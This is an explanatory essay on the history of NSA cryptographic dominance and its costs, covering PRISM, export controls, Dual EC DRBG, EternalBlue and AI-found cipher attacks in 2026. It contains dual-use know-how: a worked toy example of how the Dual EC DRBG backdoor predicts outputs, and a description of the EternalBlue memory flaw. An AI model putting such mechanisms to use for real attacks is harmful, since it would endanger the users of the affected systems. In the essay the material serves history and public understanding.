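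Yahoo resisted for longer than ITT, which had given in within three days to an appeal to its reputation. In 2007 the government told Yahoo to hand over certain foreign users' communications without individual warrants. Yahoo argued that this was unconstitutional, and the government proposed fining it $250,000 a day if it kept refusing. The secret court ordered Yahoo to comply in spring 2008. Yahoo began to do so in May, while its appeal was pending, and lost the appeal in August. The public learned the details only in 2014, when the court papers came out.

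A 2008 law set up a longer-lasting version of the arrangement, and Congress has postponed its expiry several times. The court approves the programme's rules once a year, and the government then gives companies a list of foreign accounts whose messages it wants. The part that draws on internet companies is called PRISM in Snowden's documents. According to a 2011 court opinion, the government collected more than 250 million internet communications a year under the law, about nine-tenths of them from those companies.

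The agencies also took data without the companies' consent. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data as it passed between Google's and Yahoo's data centres. Both companies encrypted those links, Google within weeks. The agencies can still get the data with a legal order, because the companies hold the keys, but secretly tapping the cables now yields only encrypted data. Much of the agencies' remaining advantage in signals intelligence therefore depends on law and on where the big companies have their headquarters, rather than on cryptanalysis.

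### A one-way flow

An agency that reads all the published research and keeps its own secret should never know less than outsiders, because it has their results plus its own. GCHQ's Williamson was reading academic papers while he worked on his secret method. The NSA also saw some research before it was published, because it helped the National Science Foundation review grant proposals. According to Johnson, the NSA used the RSA method to exchange keys in the STU-III, a government telephone for secret conversations.

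The Soviet Union also kept its cryptography secret. Boak complained in 1981 that the NSA had yet to see "a single unclassified document" about Soviet cryptography, and was spending heavily to learn the kind of thing Americans published openly. But he thought that what companies and universities offered the government might make up for the security lost through openness, especially since most military telephone calls were unprotected and the agency's own equipment was expensive and slow to arrive.

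Reading outside research helped the agencies only if they recognised what mattered in it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest published the RSA idea, which the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research had helped to fund. The NSA had reviewed his grant application beforehand. Johnson wrote that the application was worded so generally that the NSA missed the threat and returned it without comment, although the secret agencies had known the idea for about five years.

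### How the open field grew

Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who published his theory of information in 1948, gave outsiders a way to define secrecy mathematically, but few of them took up codebreaking. Johnson traced public cryptography to Shannon and wrote that it was a recognised academic pursuit from 1948 on, which is too early. Boak dated the end of the agencies' near-monopoly to about 1970. Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper made a bigger difference than Shannon's work because it posed problems that mathematicians could work on without secret knowledge, such as how hard it is to work out the secret exponents in their key exchange. RSA added the factoring of large numbers the following year.

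Boak wrote that serious open research in cryptography was funded overwhelmingly by the government, through the National Science Foundation and the military's research offices. Their grant officers mostly came from universities and believed in open research, which limited the NSA's ability to use funding to influence the field. The agency tried other ways to hold the field back, with little success.

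Researchers also set up the usual institutions of an academic field. They held the first annual Crypto conference in California in 1981 and founded the International Association for Cryptologic Research the following year. The association's online archive now adds about 2,000 papers a year. These institutions spread knowledge faster than any agency could. A student in 1995 could use a textbook to learn differential cryptanalysis, which twenty years earlier had been a secret shared by the NSA and a small team at IBM.

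Demand for cryptography grew more slowly. In 1981, four years after DES became a standard, Boak saw no rush to buy equipment that used it, and thought customers perhaps felt less threatened than the agency had expected. Banks then adopted DES widely, and in the mid-1990s web browsers began to encrypt online shopping and banking. Software companies, telephone companies and card issuers now needed their own cryptographers, so mathematicians could make a career in cryptography without a security clearance.

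### The competition for a new standard

By 1997 DES was too weak, and NIST handled its replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard, very differently. It announced a public competition in January and called for designs in September. Anyone in the world could enter, but designers had to publish their ciphers in full, explain their design choices, and give up royalties if they won. Anyone could then try to break any of the entries.

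Fifteen entries qualified in 1998, from companies such as IBM and NTT and from academics in Europe, Asia and Australia. NBS's two calls in 1973 and 1974 had produced only one serious candidate, which suggests how far skill in cipher design had spread since then. Weak entries did not last. Deutsche Telekom presented a cipher called MAGENTA at the first conference, and Biham, Shamir and four colleagues found an attack on it within days. NTT, whose earlier cipher FEAL could be broken with 128 chosen messages, entered a new design that nobody broke.

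NIST chose five finalists in 1999. Coppersmith was on the team behind IBM's entry, MARS, and Biham had helped to design another, Serpent, so people from both discoveries of differential cryptanalysis were now competing in public. At the last conference, in April 2000, NIST asked the audience for its views on the finalists. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, came first, with 86 people in favour and 10 against, and Serpent came second with 59 to 7. NIST announced in October that Rijndael had won, mainly because it combined good security with speed on very different kinds of hardware.

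Rijndael's designers could explain openly what IBM had kept secret, and anyone with the right mathematics can check their argument. The S-box comes from a published formula, and a given input difference leads to a particular output difference at most 4 times in 256, or 1 in 64, compared with 1 in 4 in DES. The mixing steps guarantee that any pattern of differences covering four rounds involves at least 25 S-boxes, so the chance that a pair of messages follows such a pattern is at most 1 in 64^25, which is 1 in 2^150. There are only 2^128 possible blocks, so an attacker would run out of messages long before finding a pair that worked, even against four of the cipher's ten or more rounds.

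As an adviser to NIST, the NSA tested how well the five AES finalists would run in hardware, and said all of them were secure enough for the government's unclassified data. In June 2003 the government also allowed AES for classified information, with any key length for Secret and 192 or 256 bits for Top Secret. The NSA had endorsed DES for some classified traffic, but now it was trusting its most sensitive material to a cipher that two foreign cryptographers had designed in public.

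### What the NSA relies on now

A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, would break RSA and Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In September 2022 the NSA published CNSA 2.0, a list of algorithms that should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers, for use in the government's classified and military systems. Every algorithm on the list is now a public NIST standard.

| Purpose | Algorithm | Designers |
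|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data | AES with 256-bit keys | Daemen and Rijmen, Belgium |
| Agreeing a key | ML-KEM | Academic and company researchers, mostly in Europe |
| Digital signatures | ML-DSA | A team that overlaps with the one behind ML-KEM |
| Hashing | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | NSA |
| Signing software updates | LMS or XMSS | Researchers at MIT (LMS) and at Darmstadt in Germany (XMSS) |

For most of the government's secrets, the NSA now chooses among ciphers designed by others and checks them, much as NIST does. Of the algorithms it has chosen, only the hash functions are its own work, though it still keeps classified algorithms for some purposes. Its use of outside ciphers gives the public some reassurance, because if the NSA knew how to break one of them, it would be gambling that no other country ever found the same method. The gamble would be large, since the government expects new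 equipment for national security systems to use the chosen algorithms from 2027.

### Skills for sale

Better ciphers led signals intelligence agencies to target the devices at either end of a conversation. A spy who controls a phone can read its messages before encryption or after decryption, and usually gains control through a software flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about. For years people assumed that only a few governments could find and use the best of these flaws.

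In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that a Saudi activist's phone had been hacked with an attack that did not require him to tap on anything. It traced the attack to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. Apple fixed the flaw in September. That December Project Zero, the Google team that hunts for unknown flaws, published an analysis of the attack. The team ranked it among the most sophisticated it had seen and judged that NSO's abilities rivalled those people had thought only a handful of states had.

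Later evidence makes NSO look less exceptional:

- In February 2022 Reuters reported that a second Israeli company, QuaDream, had been exploiting the same weakness in iPhones at about the same time.
- In February 2024 Google said that it was tracking about 40 companies in the trade. They were behind half of the previously unknown flaws that attackers were known to have used against its products and Android phones since 2014.
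- In August 2024 Google found that hackers working for the Russian government had used attacks identical or very similar to ones that NSO and another vendor, Intellexa, had used earlier. How they got them is unclear.

Others caught up in spyware differently from how they caught up in ciphers. Many of the people in Israeli spyware companies learned their trade in the country's military intelligence units. The companies sell mainly to governments, so the trade has narrowed the gap between the leading signals agencies and other states much more than the gap between states and everyone else. Even the leading agencies cannot fully control the skills they pay for. In October 2025 a former manager at an American defence contractor pleaded guilty to selling a Russian broker at least eight hacking tools meant only for the United States and its close allies.

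Some attackers may still be well ahead. The best public evidence is spyware that the Russian security company Kaspersky happened to notice on its own employees' iPhones in 2023. It got past Apple's protections partly by using a hardware feature Apple had never documented. Kaspersky could not explain how the attackers had learned of the feature and did not name a culprit. Russia's security service blamed the NSA but published no proof, and the spyware's makers remain unknown.

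### Conditions for a lead

Taken together, the cases suggest six conditions behind the agencies' lead:

1. **The state employed nearly everyone with the skill.** Few people left for outside jobs, and those who did could not use or publish what they knew. In American cryptography this began to fail around 1970. In hacking, the spyware companies broke it by hiring people whom governments had trained.
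2. **The agency had computers that outsiders could not match.** It paid for new machines before a commercial market existed. Cheap custom chips had removed much of this advantage by 1998, at least for trying keys.
3. **The agency had material to work on that others lacked.** Companies supplied much of it, first as a favour and later under legal orders. This has lasted better than the other conditions, although encryption has closed some of the routes.
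4. **Knowledge flowed one way.** The agency could read open research and keep its own results back. It still can, but this helps most when its own researchers are finding things that outsiders are not.
5. **Few outsiders would pay for the skill.** Banks, then the internet, ended this for ciphers, and government customers later created a market for hacking tools.
6. **The agency could use what it knew without revealing it.** Reading a telegram left no trace for the sender to find. Correcting a public standard showed outsiders where to look, and an attack on a phone may leave a copy behind.

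## What did the secrecy cost researchers and users?

Once outsiders began serious work on cryptography, the NSA could protect its lead only by influencing what they published, sold or adopted. Researchers faced legal bills, delays and worry, and ordinary users got weaker software. Some of the harm came from secrecy itself, because outsiders could not find out what the agency objected to or why. The rest came from the NSA's two jobs, protecting American communications and reading foreign ones, because the second gave it a motive to keep strong encryption scarce.

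### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. He warned that its articles and meetings on cryptography might break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export rules for weapons, which also covered technical information about encryption. Meyer gave only his home address, but *Science* magazine discovered that he worked for the NSA.

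Hellman and his students Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), Hellman had earlier tried to keep out of the agency's way, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid. Stanford's lawyer advised him that publishing was legal, though a court might disagree. The university would defend him, the lawyer said, but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The students wanted to speak anyway. After talking to their families, they let Hellman give the papers while they stood beside him on the stage, and nobody prosecuted them.

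The staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in 1978 that Meyer had written his letter on his own initiative, without prompting from any NSA official. They also found no direct or indirect government harassment of scientists. But they thought the vague federal rules created an uncertainty "not conducive to creative scholarly work". One employee's letter could alarm a whole field because researchers had no reliable way to learn what the rules meant.

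### Grants with conditions

The Senate staff also cleared the NSA of pressing the National Science Foundation (NSF) to refuse grants. The House Committee on Government Operations read the letters between the two agencies and took a harsher view in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

In April 1977 David Boak, who wrote the NSA's internal history of communications security, visited the NSF with another NSA official. They suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The NSF's lawyers had looked for such a rule two years earlier and found none. Fred Weingarten, who ran the grant programme, agreed to send the NSA proposals for comment, but refused to accept reviews of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why". Three weeks later the NSA thanked the NSF for agreeing to consider the security implications of grants,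 which Weingarten's superior said he had never agreed to do. The House Committee on Government Operations found no law, policy or regulation behind the agency's claims, but did not try to determine whether they were official policy or the work of a few employees.

The dispute began again in 1980, when Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wrote to the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSA had decided that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. The NSF told Adleman it would not fund part of his work, and the next day Inman phoned to offer him NSA funding. Adleman declined, fearing that the agency might classify his results and cut off his funding if he objected.

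After press coverage, the NSF approved Adleman's grant in December 1980, on the new condition that he report any result that might need classifying and hold back publication for up to sixty days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the wording, and he did not get his grant until September 1981. Neither man lost his funding, so the Senate staff's finding still holds in a narrow sense. But this happened two years after the staff's report, and it shows the NSA trying to choose who paid for work it worried about.

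### The secrecy orders of 1978

A 1951 law lets a defence agency have the Patent Office forbid an inventor from disclosing an invention. In April 1978, the same month the Senate staff reported no harassment, the NSA used this power against two private cipher inventions.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, applied to patent an encryption device and received an order that threatened him with two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described its principles to anyone except federal agents. The order gave no reason, end date or means of appeal. His chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June. Inman called it a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print.

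The other case took longer. Four inventors working in a Seattle garage had designed the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio. They planned to sell it for about $200, when comparable devices cost several thousand. *Data Privacy*, a Reason magazine article based partly on the inventors' account, suggested that the NSA's concern was the low price. The agency's general counsel told the inventors only that its reasons were classified. Inman later said that his senior staff had disagreed about the device and that he had chosen to "err on the side of national security".

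The NSA had the order lifted in October, a month after *Science* published the story. By then the inventors had only a few days left to apply for foreign patents and could afford to file only in Canada. They had spent $30,000 on lawyers, almost as much as the $33,000 they had spent developing the scrambler.

Few inventors had this experience. Inman testified in 1980 that the NSA had seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old, and that a board of senior staff now had to approve any new one. The indirect effects are harder to count. The Seattle group did not apply for a patent on its next product, an encryption device for home computers. The State Department then told the group it needed a licence to export the device. According to Reason, the group gave up foreign sales rather than hand over its diagrams and a record of its customers.

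### Voluntary review of papers

Inman wanted Congress to let the government classify private research on cryptography, as it could already do with atomic energy. He failed because Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

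The group considered compulsory review of papers and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. An outline that most members approved in October 1980 would still have let the government ask a court to block publication. The plan that Denning (1981), in *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*, presented to computer scientists the following year had no compulsion in it. It worked as follows:

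1. An author sent a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
2. The agency returned it promptly with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, and explained them as far as it could.
3. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal could ignore the outcome.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It raised concerns about two and settled both with the authors. Wallerstein estimated that the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the review covered a fair share of them, but it changed very little. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, but it never did. The NSA worried instead that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through while reviewers and journal editors were reading it at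 the same time.

Inman recalled that the arrangement lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein had already doubted that it would suit other sciences. The arrangement depended on a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, on an agency that understood their subject, and on papers that seldom caused trouble.

### Export controls

Export rules harmed the public more, because they affected what people could buy. Until the end of 1996 the United States classed most encryption software as a munition. From 1992 companies could get quick export approval for software with keys of 40 bits or fewer, so some sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found the key to a session of Netscape's exported web browser in eight days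 using about 120 ordinary workstations. At the speed of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's 1998 machine, the search would have taken 12 seconds.

The government had heard early on that this might backfire. In *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department's NTIA, Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) argued that the growing vulnerability of civilian computer systems might threaten national security. The rules also did damage after they ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that many web servers would still accept the old export-strength keys if an attacker tampered with the start of a connection. One of those servers hosted the NSA's public website, and the researchers broke its key in under eight hours using about $100 worth of rented computing.

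The rules could also be absurd. In 1994 the State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed source code for several ciphers, but refused to let him export a disk containing the same code.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court. He had written Snuffle, a method for turning a hash function into a cipher. The sender hashes a secret key together with material that the receiver also has, and combines the result with the message. The receiver computes the same hash and uses it to recover the message. Anyone could export a hash function without a licence, which suggested that restricting ciphers made little technical sense. In 1992 the State Department told Bernstein that his paper and code were munitions and that he needed a licence to publish them where foreigners could read them.

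Bernstein sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is constitutionally protected speech, and later that the licensing system was unlawful because it set officials no firm deadlines and gave applicants no proper route to a court. Justice Department lawyers had raised similar doubts in 1978. An appeal panel upheld her by two votes to one in May 1999, but the full court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled that ruling. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. From January 2000 anyone could post source code publicly after notifying the government, and companies could export most strong encryption. *Bernstein v. United States* therefore left no binding precedent, though a different appeal court accepted in 2000 that source code is protected speech. The software industry had also lobbied against the controls for years, so it is hard to tell how much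 the lawsuit contributed to the change.

### A standard that users stopped trusting

The NSA could also harm users by casting doubt on a sound standard. In 1986 it announced that it would stop endorsing products based on DES in 1988. It planned to supply manufacturers with sealed modules containing secret ciphers instead. The agency explained that DES was so widely used that it had become a worthwhile target. Some users concluded that DES was no longer safe, and reportedly put off buying any protection.

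*Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, a 1987 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that the American Bankers Association spent 16 months explaining its members' needs to the NSA. The association's spokesmen said the banks had "lost momentum" in improving their security. The bankers could not check whether the NSA had broken DES or was just being careful, because the agency would not discuss the subject. The study called the conflict between the agency's intelligence work and its efforts to protect civilian systems "inherent".

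### Dual EC DRBG

The strongest evidence that the conflict did damage comes from a random-number generator. Encryption software constantly needs new random numbers, especially for keys. It usually calculates many of them from a small amount of true randomness. An eavesdropper who can predict these numbers can work out the keys, however good the cipher is.

In 2006 NIST published four approved methods for generating random-looking numbers. The NSA had designed one of them, Dual EC DRBG, which has two public constants and a secret internal number that it replaces at every step. It works with points on an elliptic curve, a curve defined by a certain kind of equation, but its weakness also appears in arithmetic with remainders after division by 17.

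Suppose the constants are 3 and 5, and the secret internal number is 7. The generator does the following:

- To produce an output, it raises 3 to the power 7 and divides by 17. The remainder, which anyone may see, is 11.
- To replace its internal number, it raises 5 to the power 7 and divides by 17. The remainder, which stays secret, is 10.
- It then produces its next output from 10, which gives 8.

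Whoever picked the constants may know how they are related. Here, 5 is the remainder when 3 to the power 5 is divided by 17. Someone who knows that power can raise the public output, 11, to the power 5 and divide by 17. The remainder, 10, is the new internal number, from which they can calculate the next output, 8, and every later one. This is the arithmetic of Williamson's key exchange, with the same numbers. The new internal number corresponds to the shared key, which whoever chose the constants can compute from each output.

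With full-size numbers, nobody can feasibly find the hidden power from the constants alone. The real generator also drops 16 of the 256 bits of each output, so an attacker who knows the hidden power has to try 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and compare the results with a little more output, which a home computer can do quickly.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the problem in a short talk at the Crypto conference in August 2007. They chose their own constants and showed that about 32 bytes of output were enough to predict the rest. They were careful not to accuse NIST or the NSA of having done the same. Other cryptographers had already shown that the outputs were slightly uneven, and the method was far slower than the alternatives in the standard, so few people seemed to have any reason to use it.

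Some products did use it, though. RSA Security, founded by the inventors of RSA, had made it the default in a widely used software toolkit. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a contract that included this choice. RSA Security denied knowingly weakening its products.

### What the leaks settled

In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica published parts of Snowden's documents on the NSA's efforts against encryption. A budget request described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. The *New York Times* reported that internal memos, which it did not publish, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers had found.

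NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC DRBG within days and reopened the standard for comment. A NIST official said in Route Fifty's *NSA reports prompt NIST to reopen public review of crypto standards* (2013) that the agency had found no sign of a weakness, deliberate or not, in the documents under review. The statement was strange, given that the Microsoft talk had described a possible backdoor six years earlier. NIST removed the algorithm from its draft in April 2014 and from the final standard in 2015.

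The evidence for the NSA's role varies in strength:

- **Established:** The NSA designed the method and supplied the constants. Whoever generated them could have kept the hidden power.
- **Well supported:** The agency discouraged a safe alternative. In 2004 a NIST employee asked where one of the constants had come from. A contractor working on the standard replied that it could have been generated in a way that left no room for a secret, but that the "NSA kyboshed this idea". NIST released the emails after the leaks.
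- **Inferred:** The NSA kept the hidden power and used it to read traffic. Nobody outside has seen the number or identified a message that the agency read with it.

The inference that the NSA planted a trap door is strong. The agency had the opportunity, a budget for this purpose and a preference for constants that nobody could check, and an innocent designer could easily have removed the suspicion. Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the method as soon as researchers saw the potential for a trap door, and called its failure to do so regrettable. He did not say whether the trap door existed.

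This kind of back door is useful to anyone who can change the constant. The network company Juniper used Dual EC DRBG in its firewalls with its own constant. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced the constant, which probably let them decrypt customers' private connections. Juniper discovered the change in December 2015. Bloomberg News reported in 2021 that the company's investigation had pointed to hackers linked to the Chinese government.

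After the leaks, NIST's outside advisers reviewed how it makes cryptographic standards. They recommended that NIST build up enough expertise of its own to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST adopted revised procedures in March 2016. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

### Simon and Speck

Dual EC DRBG hurt the prospects of the NSA's next public ciphers. In June 2013, three months before the leaks about encryption, the agency published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices with little computing power. The United States proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies.

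Experts from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, objected when the NSA proposed two of its ciphers, Simon and Speck, as ISO standards. "I don't trust the designers," Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters in 2017. Delegates also complained that the NSA was slow to explain its design choices and left some technical questions unanswered. The agency withdrew all but the strongest versions, but ISO's cryptography experts rejected those in April 2018. A separate ISO committee accepted both ciphers that year for radio identification tags.

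Nobody has found a practical attack on either cipher, and the published attacks work only on versions with well under the full number of rounds. If the designs are as good as they seem, users lost two efficient ciphers because of the NSA's reputation. The loss was small, however. Google had planned to use Speck to encrypt storage on cheap Android phones, but it dropped the idea in 2018 and built an alternative, Adiantum, around a cipher by Daniel Bernstein, the former student who had sued over Snuffle.

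The ISO delegates could judge a cipher themselves, which the NSF could not do in the 1970s, and the NSA's technical skill no longer gave it authority with them.

### EternalBlue

Secrecy about software flaws has done the most visible harm. EternalBlue was an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers through network file sharing. When Windows converted a list of file attributes from an old format to a new one, it calculated the list's new length but stored only half of the number correctly, so the recorded length could be about twice what it should have been. Windows then copied too much data into too small a space, and an attacker could use the excess to take control of the machine without the victim clicking on anything.

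Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years and that it produced a great deal of intelligence. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members have not been publicly identified, began to publish stolen NSA tools. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue.

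On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that spread between computers using EternalBlue, encrypted their files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June another program, NotPetya, spread using EternalBlue and other methods. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion.

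Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry struck, so slow patching was partly to blame. But if the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, most of the infected machines would probably have been patched long before anyone built WannaCry.

### Deciding whether to tell

The US government has a procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It dates from about 2010, and the White House published its rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to an office that the NSA runs. Other agencies say whether they have an interest, and a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and the CIA, decides whether to tell the manufacturer. If its members cannot agree, they vote. Each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. Flaws that the government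 obtained under confidentiality agreements can escape the process, which matters because governments buy many of their hacking tools from companies.

The board has to weigh the value of the intelligence against the chance that somebody else will find the same flaw. A 2017 RAND study of more than 200 hacking tools found that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of the flaws within a year. A Harvard study the same year estimated 15 to 20 percent for flaws in browsers and other widely used software. If the yearly rate stays constant, the chance of rediscovery within five years, roughly the time the NSA kept EternalBlue, is about 25 percent on RAND's figure and 56 to 67 percent on Harvard's. Neither estimate covers theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue.

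In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its review. Manufacturers had already fixed some of the others, and the agency kept the rest secret. The percentage is a poor measure of harm, since a single flaw like EternalBlue can do more damage than a hundred minor ones. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had kept secret in earlier years, but did not say how many it was still keeping.

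### The case for the agencies

The NSA's secret knowledge sometimes helped the public. DES resisted differential cryptanalysis because people who knew the attack had designed or checked its S-boxes. Publishing the attack in 1974 would have exposed users of weaker ciphers before they had anything better. But secrecy also left the designers of later ciphers, such as NTT's FEAL, unaware of the danger, and it protected users only as long as no hostile intelligence service discovered the attack independently.

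The agency also had a practical reason to worry about publication, because a published idea could shorten the useful life of equipment that was expensive to replace. According to Wallerstein, some of the government's encryption equipment in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030.

Open research did less damage than the agency expected. Inman told Stanford Magazine that customers outside governments adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he had feared, so the NSA lost access to less foreign traffic than he had expected. He also said that in hindsight he would have been more interested in how quickly the academics' ciphers could protect American companies and the government.

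### Secrecy or two jobs?

An agency whose only job was to protect American communications would still have caused some of these problems. It would have had secret ciphers and might have tried to suppress inventions that resembled them. It could also have unsettled the banks by refusing to explain why it was abandoning DES. Hellman would have had trouble learning which subjects to avoid.

But that agency would have had no reason to press for a shorter DES key, hold exported software to 40 bits, put a trap door in a random-number generator or keep a Windows flaw to itself for five years. The NSA had reason to do these things only because it also read other people's messages. Secrecy made the harm worse, since users could not protect themselves against weaknesses they did not know about. Researchers therefore suffered mainly from secrecy, and ordinary users mainly from the conflict between the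 NSA's two jobs. Both problems hurt Simon and Speck, because delegates suspected the NSA's motives and could not get full answers to their questions.

Splitting the NSA would remove the conflict, but it might also cut the defenders off from the codebreakers' knowledge, which made DES so strong. In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and intelligence branches in 2016, and the Cybersecurity Directorate it created in 2019 reports to the same director as the codebreakers.

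## Who leads now that AI systems find attacks on ciphers?

In 2026 the most striking new attacks on ciphers came from AI companies. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published one set in July and another in November. On 2 December the NSA warned of a further, unpublished discovery that AI companies had reported to the government. Going by what is public, the companies are now ahead of universities at finding attacks with AI, but it is much harder to say whether they are ahead of the NSA.

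### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, had reached the third round of a NIST competition after two years of expert review. Its public key describes a simple grid of points after a secret rotation, and a forger has to work out the rotation. Some grids have symmetries, just as squared paper looks the same after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry would help an attacker, but they had not shown whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid. In July Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found one.

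| Version | Estimated work to find the key, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The estimates for the two larger versions count logic gate operations and come from Anthropic's announcement on a NIST forum, as reported by The Hacker News (2026). Both versions are still impractical to attack. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its old strength, which would remove much of the reason for choosing it. Its designers withdrew it from the competition the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. One of them, Leo Ducas, told Leiden University (2026) that the team had wanted to explore a new direction and had succeeded in getting people to test it seriously.

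The attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

The second July result concerned AES-128, which has ten rounds. Anthropic attacked a seven-round version, as academics often do to see how much safety margin a cipher has. The best earlier attacks of this type built an enormous table in advance and looked up partial results in it. At one stage the attacker had to try 256 possible values. Mythos found a way to label the partial results so that the label is the same for all 256 values, and the attacker no longer has to try each one. The new labels take longer to calculate, but with some other savings the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than before. It still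 needs 2^105 chosen messages, and even the 2^47 needed against DES were unrealistic.

Mythos ended its first runs with messages that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher, and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new. It then took about a week to develop the attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was right.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained why the HAWK attack is easier to check than the AES attack in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, on his blog Cryptography Engineering. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on the scheme's smallest version and see whether it recovers the key. Nobody can run the AES attack, so experts have to work through the argument, and AI models are better at producing convincing results than correct ones. The HAWK result is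 therefore the stronger evidence, and HAWK's designers, who had the most reason to dispute it, gave up the scheme.

Anthropic also described an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. It takes under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best earlier one needed about 2^86 steps. The company had tested the attack on random keys but was still working out its limits.

### The lattice papers

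On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results from unreleased Claude models. The main paper concerns the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the NIST standards for agreeing keys and signing data that the NSA has chosen for its post-quantum list.

Both standards depend on a problem called learning with errors. Suppose a secret consists of the numbers 3 and 5. Its owner adds 2 times the first to 4 times the second and divides by 17. The remainder is 9, but the owner adds a small random error and publishes 10. If the published answers were exact, anyone could find the secret by solving simultaneous equations. Nobody knows a fast way to find it when every answer contains an error and there are hundreds of secret numbers. The problem is equivalent to finding a nearby point in a grid, or lattice, with hundreds of dimensions, so it belongs to lattice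 cryptography.

In an unstructured lattice, every equation has its own random multipliers, so the keys are long. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, in which one row of multipliers, shifted in a fixed pattern, supplies many equations. This makes the keys shorter and the calculations faster, but also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. HAWK and GCHQ's Soliloquy both failed for a similar reason.

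Anthropic's method uses this pattern, on a quantum computer, to solve some structured problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. The term describes how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, and is little guide to how much work a problem of a given size takes. As a made-up example, suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n, while a new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ n)^2).

| Size of problem (n) | Old attack | New attack |
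|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2^128 | 2^490 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^1,440 |

In this example, the new attack is far slower than the old one at size 128, about as fast at 1,024 and much faster at 4,096. Anyone using size 128 can ignore it, but can no longer assume that larger keys will add as much strength as before.

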